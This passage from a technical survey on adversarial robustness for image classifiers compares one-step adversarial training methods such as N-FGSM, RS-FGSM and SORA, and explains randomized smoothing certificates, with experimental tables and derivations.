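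This experiment supports the idea that a pattern shared by a class contributes to the collapse. The overlap between classes is harder to interpret, because a trigger that reveals the label should differ from class to class. Zhao and colleagues describe the trigger as weak, so it could be a small component that a comparison of whole patterns misses. Avoiding the collapse did not make the modified network very robust, as its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 14.76%.

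In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) examined the network's weights instead of the perturbations. Pan retrained a network with plain FGSM at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and saved it every 100 batches, along with a running average of its weights. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The network with averaged weights kept a PGD accuracy of 44% to 46%.

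Pan then evaluated the network at points along the straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the training attack at each point. For checkpoints after the collapse, PGD accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value along this line, while the training loss changed by at most 7.5%. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training does nothing to bring them back.

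The robustness of the averaged weights is weaker evidence than it looks. Each update contributes 0.05% to the average, so 100 updates replace about 5% of it, and a sudden change in the weights would take time to show up. Pan also assumes that the drift has no constant direction, but notes that this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, the method used in the measurements. Resetting the network to its averaged weights also failed with plain FGSM training. The resets worked with a different method that also keeps the network's scores on clean and attacked images close together. That method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the resets and in none with them.

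These explanations are partly compatible. A network could drift into a region where the loss has narrow peaks, produce abnormal examples there, and learn to use the perturbation as a clue to the label. Pan's data, which have a finer time scale, give some support to a gradual start. The agreement between the directions of the training attack and PGD declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy fell.

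The two accounts conflict over whether the collapse lowers the training loss. If the network learns a clue to the label, its loss on FGSM examples should fall, and the jump in FGSM accuracy from 43.5% to 86.7% that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded suggests a large fall. Pan found almost no change in the training loss and no improvement at the collapsed end of the line. The weights may drift first and the network exploit the perturbation later, which Pan could have missed by concentrating on the batches around the collapse. The difference may also come from Pan's method of recomputing the averages used in the network's normalisation layers before each test. Pan reports that the effect disappears without this step. Tracking the FGSM loss of the same network from before the collapse to the end of training, with and without that step, would help decide between these explanations.

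## Noise larger than epsilon, without clipping

RS-FGSM keeps both its starting noise and its final perturbation within epsilon. De Jorge and colleagues dropped both limits in Noise-FGSM (N-FGSM), which allows starting noise larger than epsilon and does not clip the final perturbation. Training takes no longer than with plain FGSM. On CIFAR-10 with epsilon at 16/255, N-FGSM reaches 27.67% robust accuracy under PGD-50-10, while RS-FGSM training ends with 0%.

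### One training step

The method has two settings, the half-width k of the noise and the step size α. One training step looks like this:

```
η  = uniform noise between −k and k, one value per pixel   # default k = 2ε
x′ = x + η                                                 # noisy copy
g  = gradient of L(θ, x′, y) with respect to x′
x″ = x′ + α · sign(g)                                      # default α = ε
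θ  = update(θ, gradient of L(θ, x″, y) with respect to θ)
```

With the default settings, a pixel can end up as much as 3ε from its clean value, which is 24 brightness levels when ε is 8/255. On average, half of the pixels end up more than ε from their clean values, so the network almost never trains on an image from the neighbourhood in which a tester will later attack it.

De Jorge and colleagues justify using larger noise without clipping by treating the noise as data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image. Many training programs crop and flip an image at random before attacking it. A crop can change pixel values by far more than epsilon, but these programs measure epsilon from the crop and don't clip the attacked crop back to the neighbourhood of the original photograph. If noise is another such alteration, the attack should likewise start from the noisy copy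 and be allowed to change each pixel by up to epsilon from there. The size of the noise then no longer depends on the size of the attack.

RS-FGSM treats the noise as part of the attack, so the noise and the gradient step together must stay within epsilon. The analogy with cropping explains why training can treat the two separately, but it does not show that this helps, so the case for N-FGSM rests on experiments. Unlike a crop, a noisy copy of a photograph is not a natural image, and robustness is still tested around the clean image.

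Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier had already added uniform noise before an FGSM step in *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020). In *SORA* (2026), Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues note that this earlier method shares the name N-FGSM and also leaves the perturbation unclipped.

### What clipping does to the gradient step

Suppose epsilon is 8 brightness levels and both methods draw noise of +7 for the same pixel. If the gradient is positive, RS-FGSM adds its usual step of 10, which gives +17, and clips the result to +8, so the gradient step has moved the pixel by one level instead of ten. N-FGSM adds 8 and keeps the result, +15, so its gradient step has moved the pixel by the full eight levels.

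If the gradient is negative, RS-FGSM ends at −3 and N-FGSM at −1, and both take their full step. Clipping shortens RS-FGSM's ten-level step unless the noise has moved the pixel at least two levels in the opposite direction. It removes the most when the noise has already moved the pixel far in the direction of the step.

Clipping removes more of the gradient step when the noise is wider. If the noise on a pixel is +13, clipping gives +8 with or without a positive step, so the step has no effect on that pixel.

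De Jorge and colleagues measured how much clipping shrinks the gradient step. They used an "effective step size", the L2 distance between the perturbations with and without the gradient step, divided by the L2 norm of the image. The effective step stayed at its full size without clipping, but clipping shrank it and made the perturbations more like random noise.

The table estimates the size of the effect from a calculation for one pixel, with a step of ε and noise independent of the gradient's sign. The calculation leaves out the division by the image's norm.

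| Half-width of the noise | Average share of the step that survives clipping | Root-mean-square effective step |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 75% | 0.82ε |
| 2ε | 50% | 0.65ε |
| 4ε | 25% | 0.46ε |

When the noise has a half-width of 2ε, clipping removes the whole step from a quarter of the pixels, none of it from another quarter, and half of it on average from the rest. Combining N-FGSM's wide noise with RS-FGSM's clipping would therefore mean training on a much weaker attack.

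### Longer perturbations that do not cause a collapse

N-FGSM's perturbation is the sum of the noise and the gradient step. If the two are independent, its root-mean-square change per pixel is

$$\sqrt{\frac{k^2}{3} + \alpha^2} = \sqrt{\frac{4\epsilon^2}{3} + \epsilon^2} = 1.53\,\epsilon.$$

| Training attack | Root-mean-square change per pixel | L2 length on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM, step 1.25ε | 0.89ε | 1.54 |
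| FGSM | ε | 1.74 |
| N-FGSM | 1.53ε | 2.66 |

Independence is an approximation, because the program computes the gradient at the noisy copy, so a pixel's noise can affect the sign of that pixel's gradient. De Jorge and colleagues also estimated the lengths by sampling, and their estimates were very close to the formula's values.

N-FGSM's perturbation is 72% longer than RS-FGSM's, yet N-FGSM avoids catastrophic overfitting at values of epsilon where RS-FGSM does not. This is a problem for Andriushchenko and Flammarion's view that random starts help mainly by shortening the perturbation.

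The explanation still fails if length is measured from the noisy copy, where N-FGSM relies on a linear approximation. N-FGSM's gradient step moves every pixel by the full epsilon, as in plain FGSM, and plain FGSM training collapses at 8/255. For RS-FGSM, the same measurement gives 0.95ε after clipping. N-FGSM therefore does not have the shorter perturbation by either measure, so something other than length must prevent collapse.

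### Changing the clip, the step and the noise

De Jorge and colleagues tested N-FGSM with and without clipping on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Clipping reduced robust accuracy substantially, and the reduction grew with the noise. Their results for RS-FGSM and an unclipped version with the same noise (half-width ε) and step (1.25ε) isolate the effect of clipping, because the two methods differ in nothing else.

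| Noise ε, step 1.25ε | Clean accuracy | PGD-50-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped (RS-FGSM) | 84.05% | 46.08% |
| Not clipped | 77.32% | 49.68% |

Removing the clip raised robust accuracy by 3.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 6.7 points. Much of this is the usual effect of a stronger training attack. Reducing the unclipped step to 0.75ε gave 85.03% clean accuracy and 44.44% robust accuracy, and a step of ε gave 81.57% and 48.16%. Linear interpolation between these two results gives 45.5% robust accuracy at RS-FGSM's clean accuracy, slightly below RS-FGSM's robust accuracy. Omitting the clip therefore does not clearly improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy at 8/255. It helps at larger epsilon, where RS-FGSM collapses.

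The size of the noise mainly determines whether training collapses. The next table gives PGD-50-10 accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, without clipping.

| Half-width of the noise | Step 6/255 | Step 8/255 | Step 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε/2 | 44.14% | 47.93% | 0.00% |
| ε | 44.44% | 48.16% | 49.68% |
| 2ε | 44.44% | 48.12% | 49.77% |

The amount of noise barely affects robust accuracy as long as training does not collapse, but larger steps need more noise to prevent collapse. Noise of half-width ε/2 is enough for a step of 8/255 but not 10/255, and noise of half-width ε is not enough for 12/255. Without noise, robust accuracy was zero even with large steps.

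Adding noise with a half-width of ε/2 to the full FGSM step of 8/255 raised robust accuracy to 47.93%, compared with 0% for plain FGSM in the same experiments. This happened without shortening the perturbation, whose root-mean-square change was 1.04ε, slightly longer than that of plain FGSM.

Increasing the noise also lowers clean accuracy less than increasing the step does. Doubling the noise half-width from ε to 2ε, with the step at ε, lowered clean accuracy by one point. Increasing the step from ε to 1.25ε, with the noise half-width at ε, lowered it by more than four points. This fits the fact that random perturbations seldom move an image far towards a decision boundary.

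The distribution of the noise made almost no difference. De Jorge and colleagues repeated the nine experiments with Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation, and every robust accuracy was within 0.25 points of the result for uniform noise. The one combination that had collapsed with uniform noise also collapsed with Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so a strict bound on the noise seems unnecessary as well.

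### Training at a larger epsilon than in the test

Since N-FGSM trains on perturbations larger than epsilon, its advantage might come simply from training against a stronger attack than the one used in testing. De Jorge and colleagues checked this by training several methods at 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255 and testing them all at 8/255. ZeroGrad is a one-step method that leaves the pixels with the smallest gradient entries unchanged. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by PGD-50-10 accuracy.

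| Training method | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 12/255 | Trained at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86.41% / 0.00% | 80.60% / 0.00% | 77.14% / 0.00% |
| RS-FGSM | 84.05% / 46.08% | 65.22% / 0.00% | 76.66% / 0.00% |
| ZeroGrad | 82.62% / 47.08% | 78.11% / 46.43% | 75.42% / 45.63% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.90% / 48.14% | 73.29% / 50.60% | 61.30% / 46.67% |
| N-FGSM | 80.58% / 48.12% | 71.46% / 50.23% | 63.18% / 46.46% |

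A larger training epsilon did not make FGSM or RS-FGSM as stable as N-FGSM. N-FGSM at 8/255 has a root-mean-square change of 12.2/255 and scored 48.12%. Plain FGSM trained at 12/255 has almost the same root-mean-square change, 12/255, but scored 0%. RS-FGSM collapsed when trained at 12/255, with a smaller change than N-FGSM (10.7/255), and when trained at 16/255, with a larger one (14.2/255).

Training at 12/255 raised GradAlign's robust accuracy by about 2.5 points but lowered its clean accuracy by 8.6 points. A larger training epsilon had nearly the same effect on N-FGSM. At 16/255, both methods had lower clean and robust accuracy than at 8/255. Training against a much stronger attack than the one used in the test can therefore reduce robustness.

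N-FGSM needs both the noise and the gradient step. Training on uniform noise without the step improved robustness at small values of epsilon but did little at larger ones, which is consistent with the earlier experiments on noise training.

### Accuracy on three datasets

De Jorge and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100, which has images the same size as CIFAR-10's but 100 classes. They trained an 18-layer network for 30 epochs on the two CIFAR datasets and 15 on SVHN. The table gives PGD-50-10 accuracy at the epsilon used in training, averaged over three runs.

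| Dataset and epsilon | RS-FGSM | GradAlign | N-FGSM | Two-step PGD | Ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46.08% | 48.14% | 48.12% | 49.58% | 51.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 12/255 | 0.00% | 34.51% | 36.43% | 38.13% | 39.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 0.00% | 26.64% | 27.67% | 9.60% | 32.22% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 0.01% | 25.80% | 26.46% | 27.38% | 28.55% |
| CIFAR-100, 16/255 | 0.00% | 13.62% | 14.34% | 4.79% | 16.59% |
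| SVHN, 8/255 | 0.00% | 43.85% | 45.63% | 20.68% | 53.95% |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 0.00% | 23.62% | 26.13% | 0.02% | 37.65% |

N-FGSM matches or slightly exceeds GradAlign in every row. It takes about a third of the compute to train because it does not need GradAlign's computationally demanding penalty.

Two-step PGD was more robust than N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 at epsilon values of 8/255 and 12/255, but it took about one and a half times as much computation. At 16/255, its results varied by more than 13 points between runs, which suggests that only some runs collapsed. Ten-step PGD training was always the most robust method, and its lead over N-FGSM on SVHN grew from 8 points at 8/255 to more than 11 at 12/255.

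N-FGSM and GradAlign both score lower under AutoAttack, a stronger test than PGD, but N-FGSM stays ahead. On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM reached 44.36% at 8/255 and GradAlign 44.11%. At 16/255, the figures were 19.00% and 18.40%, so PGD had overstated N-FGSM's robustness at that radius by almost nine points.

The default noise of 2ε did not work in every setting. SVHN at ε = 12/255 needed noise of 3ε. A wider, 28-layer network needed 4ε on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, and a smaller gradient step on SVHN at ε = 10/255 and 12/255. With this wider network, GradAlign was slightly more robust than N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255 (26.26% against 25.01%), but de Jorge and colleagues found no competitive setting for GradAlign on SVHN at ε = 6/255 or above.

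On ImageNet, the N-FGSM paper set k to 1, apparently meaning one epsilon, and shortened the gradient step to 4/255 for an epsilon of 6/255. N-FGSM scored slightly higher than RS-FGSM there, with 17.12% against 16.49% at 6/255 and 26.28% against 25.12% at 4/255. Part of N-FGSM's result came from an accidental change to the learning-rate schedule, made while debugging. The same change did not improve FGSM or RS-FGSM.

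The wide noise can also stabilise other one-step methods. GAT, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, normally uses random-sign noise. De Jorge and colleagues combined its penalty with N-FGSM, which raised the score on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 from 1.25% to 27.87%. At 10/255, where GAT does not collapse, the combination raised its score from 43.34% to 44.97%, while N-FGSM alone scored 41.56%.

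In a longer run of 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, N-FGSM did not collapse, but its robust accuracy on test images fell from 48.48% at the best checkpoint to 36.56% at the end. This is robust overfitting, and stopping at the best checkpoint avoids most of the drop.

### Where N-FGSM still collapses

No collapse occurred in these experiments, but wide noise may not always prevent one. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs, raising epsilon gradually during the first 80. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy, averaged over five runs.

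| Training method | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% |
| Five-step PGD | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% |
| Ten-step PGD | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% |

At 8/255, N-FGSM was about as robust as five-step PGD. At 16/255, the 95% confidence interval for its mean robustness was ±11.43 points, so some runs probably collapsed while others remained robust. At 24/255, it had almost no robustness.

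De Palma and colleagues added a penalty called ForwAbs to prevent this collapse. To compute it, they replace every weight in the network with its absolute value and pass a perturbation of size epsilon through the modified network. The output is an upper limit on how far the perturbation could move the original network's scores, and training keeps that limit small. The penalty restored most of the lost robustness, which supports the view that the collapse depends on how strongly the network can amplify small changes.

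De Palma and colleagues also found collapses on CIFAR-10 at large values of epsilon with an 18-layer network and 30 epochs of training. De Jorge and colleagues used the same type of network and a similar schedule but reported no collapse at 20/255 or 24/255, with PGD-50-10 accuracies of 20.62% and 15.30%. The stronger attack would lower these scores but should not by itself make them as variable as those De Palma and colleagues found. So close to the limit, small differences in the training programs or random seeds may determine whether training collapses.

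In De Palma and colleagues' experiments on SVHN, N-FGSM never collapsed with the 18-layer network, even at an epsilon of 12/255. A five-layer network also remained stable on CIFAR-10 at 24/255. The largest safe epsilon therefore depends on the network and the data, so success on one combination is weak evidence for another.

### Comparison with SORA

Teymourian and colleagues compared N-FGSM with SORA, a newer one-step method that adapts the size of the gradient step during training. SORA starts from uniform noise of half-width ε and does not clip the result to the neighbourhood. It draws a separate step size for each pixel value, uniformly between 0 and a maximum α*. Before the next batch, it adjusts α* according to how much the last step changed the gradient.

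Let $g$ be the gradient before the step and $g'$ the gradient after it. SORA computes

$$r = \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,g'_i}{\sum_i |g_i|}, \qquad \alpha^* = \min\!\left(2\epsilon,\ \frac{0.02}{1-v}\right),$$

where $v$ is a running average of $r$ over the batches. The ratio $r$ compares the slope of the loss along the step before and after taking it. If the slope has not changed, $r$ is 1 and the loss is still rising at the same rate, so a larger step is safe. If the slope has fallen by half, $r$ is 0.5, and α* becomes 0.04, or about 10/255. A negative $r$ means that the step has passed a peak, and α* drops below 5/255. When $v$ is 1 or more, SORA uses the maximum of 2ε. Training already computes both gradients if backpropagation continues as far as the pixels, so the adjustment is almost free.

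N-FGSM and SORA are almost equally robust on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Teymourian and colleagues trained both with five batch sizes, and the methods' accuracies under ten-step PGD never differed by more than 0.4 points. With the usual batch size of 128, N-FGSM scored 48.73% and SORA 48.64%. SORA's clean accuracy was about one point higher at every batch size. The similar robustness is unsurprising, because α* stayed at its maximum for nearly all of SORA's training and the adaptive rule therefore had little effect.

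The methods differ much more on two other datasets. PathMNIST contains 28-by-28-pixel colour images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, and ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. AAER is Lin, Yu and Liu's penalty on abnormal adversarial examples, combined here with N-FGSM. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255.

| Training method | PathMNIST | ImageNet-100 |
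|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% / 0.42% | 15.98% / 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% / 1.90% | 49.38% / 15.52% |
| N-FGSM with AAER | 81.43% / 1.89% | 48.26% / 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% / 35.54% | 57.26% / 18.56% |

N-FGSM gives almost no robustness on PathMNIST at the epsilon where it works well on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-100, its accuracy is three points below SORA's under attack and nearly eight points below on clean images. Strong noise with fixed settings is still competitive in 2026 on CIFAR-10, where its designers developed it, but it does not transfer reliably to images with finer textures.

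The size of the PathMNIST gap needs some caution because Teymourian and colleagues used PathMNIST to choose two of SORA's settings, while N-FGSM kept the defaults its designers had chosen for other data. SORA is also sensitive to its settings on PathMNIST, where its accuracy under ten-step PGD ranged from 19.90% to 46.85% across the 27 combinations they tried. They did search for better settings for several competing methods, but report that they found either none that worked on PathMNIST or some that did poorly on datasets such as CIFAR-10.

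### Why the noise might keep the loss smooth

After a collapse, the loss has a sharp peak between the clean image and the end of the FGSM step, so the step passes over the harmful images. De Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss around a test image for several trained networks. The surfaces for FGSM and RS-FGSM were strongly distorted, while N-FGSM's was nearly as smooth as GradAlign's. GradAlign directly penalises changes in the gradient and N-FGSM does not, so the noise must reduce the distortion indirectly.

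De Jorge and colleagues relate this to Bishop's result that training with noise penalises sensitivity to the input. Doubling the half-width from ε to 2ε makes that penalty four times as large, but its coefficient is still only 0.00066 when ε is 8/255. The penalty also depends on the average curvature, whereas the peak lies along the attack direction, and Bishop's formula describes noise without a gradient step. This penalty may be part of the explanation, but nobody has shown that one so weak can prevent a collapse.

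Teymourian and colleagues propose a different mechanism, which they call epsilon overfitting. If every training perturbation has the same size, a network can learn to classify images correctly at exactly that distance without becoming robust at smaller ones. They tested a collapsed CIFAR-10 network with FGSM steps of many sizes, including negative ones, which move the image against the gradient. Accuracy was high at 6/255 and −2/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255 and −6/255. In their view, random noise varies the training perturbations so much that the network cannot memorise one size. They note that doubling the width of the noise multiplies the volume it covers by $2^{3072}$, or about $10^{925}$.

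Over a whole image, the perturbations N-FGSM trains on vary much less in size than that volume suggests. At an epsilon of 8/255, the gradient step moves an image by 1.74 in the direction of the gradient's signs. The noise adds a random amount along the same direction with a standard deviation of 0.036, about 2% of the step, because the contributions of different pixels mostly cancel. The total length of the perturbation is also nearly constant.

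A test of SORA's components also gives little support to the idea that random step sizes matter by themselves. On PathMNIST, SORA scored 45.56% under ten-step PGD. It scored 45.35% when Teymourian and colleagues removed the random sampling of step sizes, but 17.23% when they removed the adaptive choice of the maximum step.

Variation could still matter at a smaller scale. A convolutional filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours receives only 27 values. In such a patch, N-FGSM's noise varies the size of the step by about 22%, ten times as much as over the whole image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the collapse in a small network to a single noise-amplifying filter, which suggests that an effect at this scale is plausible. Strong noise would make such a filter's output erratic during training, which could lead the network to rely on it less.

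De Jorge and colleagues measured the diversity of an image's perturbations over several epochs by counting the independent directions needed to account for 90% of their variation. Before any collapse, N-FGSM had the highest count, which is consistent with diversity preventing collapse. But after FGSM and RS-FGSM collapsed, their counts rose well above N-FGSM's. Diverse perturbations can therefore also be a symptom of collapse, when the gradient at an image changes erratically from one epoch to the next.

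## Random noise at prediction time and guaranteed robustness

Methods such as N-FGSM add noise only during training, and testers estimate the finished network's robustness by attacking it. Randomised smoothing also adds noise at prediction time. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. It can then use the share of copies that agree to calculate a radius within which no perturbation can change that answer.

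### Voting over noisy copies

The network that classifies the individual copies is the base classifier $f$. The voted classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to give under Gaussian noise:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates them from samples. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used the following procedure:

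```
c = most common answer of f on 100 noisy copies of x
k = number of times f answers c on 100,000 new noisy copies
p = lower confidence limit for the probability of c, given k
if p > 1/2:  return class c and radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p)
else:        abstain
```

The second batch has to be new, because reusing the copies that were used to choose the winning class would overstate that class's probability. With a confidence level of 99.9%, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a wrong radius for an image. If $f$ predicts the winning class on 99,100 of the 100,000 copies, the lower limit $p$ is 0.990. At σ = 0.25, the radius is then 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58 in the L2 norm.

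Clipping each noisy copy to the pixel range preserves the guarantee, because the guarantee holds for any base classifier and this clip can be treated as the first step of $f$. Noise training also clips the noise itself to within epsilon, but doing that here would change the noise's distribution, so the Gaussian formula would no longer apply.

### The radius for Gaussian noise

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) presented the first guarantee of this kind that worked for ImageNet networks. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change the output of a randomised computation. The paper used the same mathematics to limit how much a small change to an image can change the probability of each answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) obtained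 a larger radius using the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ.

Cohen and colleagues then found the largest radius that the probabilities alone can justify. At σ = 0.25, with a probability of 0.99 for the winning class and 0.01 for the runner-up, the three formulas give these radii:

| Guarantee | L2 radius |
|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues | 0.14 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.48 |
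| Cohen and colleagues | 0.58 |

The proof looks for the worst base classifier that still gives the winning class with probability $p$ at $x$. Suppose an attacker moves the image by $\delta$. The worst classifier puts its errors where noise around $x+\delta$ is most likely compared with noise around $x$. For Gaussian noise, that ratio depends only on the position along the direction of $\delta$, so the errors fill everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. The boundary must be $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away from $x$ to give the observed probability. After the move, the probability of the winning class is still at least

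$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which is above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 leaves the winner with at least 87% of the vote.

The radius has the same form as Ford and colleagues' distance to a flat boundary. Cohen and colleagues make no assumption about the boundary, however, because a flat boundary is the worst case for the voted classifier.

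The formula sets the runner-up's probability to $1-p$, its highest possible value. A separate upper limit $p_B$ for the runner-up gives the more general radius $\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$. Cohen and colleagues used the simpler form because most of the remaining votes usually go to a single class.

A voted classifier can be robust even when its certified radius is small. Cohen and colleagues constructed a base classifier whose vote never changes, however far the image moves, although the formula certifies only a tiny radius at one point. The formula uses only $p$, so the radius it gives must hold for even the least robust classifier with that value of $p$.

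### Matching the training noise to the prediction noise

An ordinary network makes a poor base classifier because it was not trained on images as noisy as the ones it has to classify. At σ = 0.25, a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 13.9 away from the original, and almost none are close to it. If the network classifies fewer than half of the copies correctly, the procedure cannot certify the correct answer. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained each base classifier on Gaussian noise with the σ used at prediction time.

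Training on noisy images suits this purpose well. The vote depends on a high probability of a correct answer under noise, and minimising the average cross-entropy over noisy copies is a smooth stand-in for maximising that probability. The same training gave limited protection when the network classified a single clean image. Li and colleagues regard the noise at prediction time as the key component, and don't claim that their noise training makes a network robust without it.

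Cohen and colleagues also varied the training noise while keeping the prediction noise at σ = 0.5. Every mismatch reduced the certified accuracy, the share of test images that the voted classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least a given size. Training with too little noise seemed to do more harm than training with too much. Ford and colleagues' ImageNet network was also far less accurate on noisy photographs when trained without noise.

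With matched noise, Cohen and colleagues obtained these certified accuracies on CIFAR-10. The column for radius 0 gives the accuracy on clean images.

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

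More noise extends the guarantee to larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network reaches about 95% on clean images, so even σ = 0.25 lowers accuracy by about 18 points. The sudden drops to zero occur because the number of samples limits the radius that can be guaranteed. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit for $p$ is 0.99993, and the radius cannot exceed 3.81σ.

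On ImageNet, the best certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. The networks that achieved these results had clean accuracies of 67%, 57% and 44%, respectively. These figures date from 2019, so they illustrate the trade-off better than they show what smoothing can achieve today.

Later methods are designed to avoid training a base classifier from scratch for each noise level. *Denoised smoothing* removes noise from each copy before passing it to an existing classifier. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) instead adapts an existing network to the noise with fine-tuning that trains few parameters.

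### A guarantee from uniform noise

Bounded noise also gives a guarantee, which Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, derived from the overlap of two cubes. Suppose the noise is uniform between −λ and λ for every pixel. The noisy copies of $x$ fill a cube of side 2λ, and those of $x+\delta$ fill an equal cube shifted by $\delta$. Moving pixel $i$ by $|\delta_i|$ leaves a fraction $1 - |\delta_i|/2\lambda$ of the side in common. The share of the first cube that lies outside the second is therefore

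$$v = 1 - \prod_i \left(1 - \frac{|\delta_i|}{2\lambda}\right) \le \frac{\|\delta\|_1}{2\lambda}.$$

In the worst case, the base classifier is correct everywhere in the part that the shift removes and wrong everywhere in the part that it adds. The probability of the winning class then falls from $p$ to $p - v$. The vote stays the same if $p - v$ is above one half, which is certain whenever

$$\|\delta\|_1 < 2\lambda\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

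For a two-pixel image with λ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.9, the radius is 0.4. If an attacker changes the pixels by 0.2 and 0.1, the squares share 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of their area, so the winning class has a probability of at least 0.9 − 0.28 = 0.62.

Unlike the Gaussian radius, this one cannot exceed λ, even if every copy gives the same answer. When the two cubes do not overlap, the votes around $x$ contain no information about the votes around $x+\delta$. Lee and colleagues considered the radius inadequate and presented it mainly to illustrate their method.

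Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, found that uniform noise works well in practice against perturbations with a bounded L1 norm. They compared it with Laplace noise, the previous best choice, using the noise level that gave the highest certified accuracy at each radius. Stability training adds a penalty when the network's outputs on clean and noisy copies of an image differ.

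| L1 radius | CIFAR-10: Laplace | Uniform | Uniform with stability training | ImageNet: Laplace | Uniform | Uniform with stability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 70% | 70% | 48% | 55% | 60% |
| 1.0 | 39% | 59% | 60% | 40% | 49% | 55% |
| 2.0 | 16% | 43% | 47% | 26% | 42% | 48% |
| 4.0 | 3% | 18% | 28% | 14% | 25% | 39% |

A radius of 4.0 requires λ to be at least 4, so the noise on one pixel can be four times the range from black to white. The network can still recognise some images because it can average the noise over many pixels.

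At equal standard deviations, uniform noise guarantees a larger L1 radius than Gaussian noise only if $p$ is below about 0.93. For example, with a standard deviation of 0.25 and $p$ = 0.99, the radius is 0.42 for uniform noise and 0.58 for Gaussian noise. This agrees with a theorem of Yang, Duan and colleagues, who prove that cube-shaped noise is best against L1 perturbations for images where the vote is close.

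### Why a per-pixel guarantee is so small

The per-pixel neighbourhood is itself a cube, so uniform noise might seem the natural choice for an L-infinity bound. In fact it does very badly. If every pixel moves by ε, the two cubes share only $(1 - \epsilon/2\lambda)^d$ of their volume. For uniform noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, λ is 0.433, and a shift of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 leaves an overlap of about one part in $10^{49}$. Lee and colleagues' radius for this case is

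$$\epsilon < 2\lambda\left(1 - (1.5 - p)^{1/d}\right).$$

At $p$ = 0.99, the guarantee covers changes of only 0.05/255 per pixel, and a unanimous vote would hardly raise that limit. Covering changes of 8/255 would require noise with a half-width of about 72, when pixel values range from 0 to 1.

Gaussian noise does better, but its guarantee is also small. An L2 ball of radius $R$ contains the cube of half-width ε only if it reaches the corners, which are $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ away. The per-pixel guarantee is therefore

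$$\epsilon = \frac{R}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{0.58}{55.4} = 0.0105, \quad \text{or about } 2.7/255,$$

for σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.99 on CIFAR-10. For an ImageNet photograph with the same σ and $p$, it is 0.38/255, less than half a brightness level. No better formula can fix this, because Cohen and colleagues proved that any perturbation longer than $R$ changes the vote for some base classifier with the same $p$.

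A per-pixel bound of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to an L2 radius of 0.43, where Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracy is at least 43%. A bound of 8/255 corresponds to a radius of 1.74, where it is at most 14%. The adversarially trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues scores 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The gap reflects both a real difference in robustness and a difference between the tests, because an attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, while the 14% comes from a proof.

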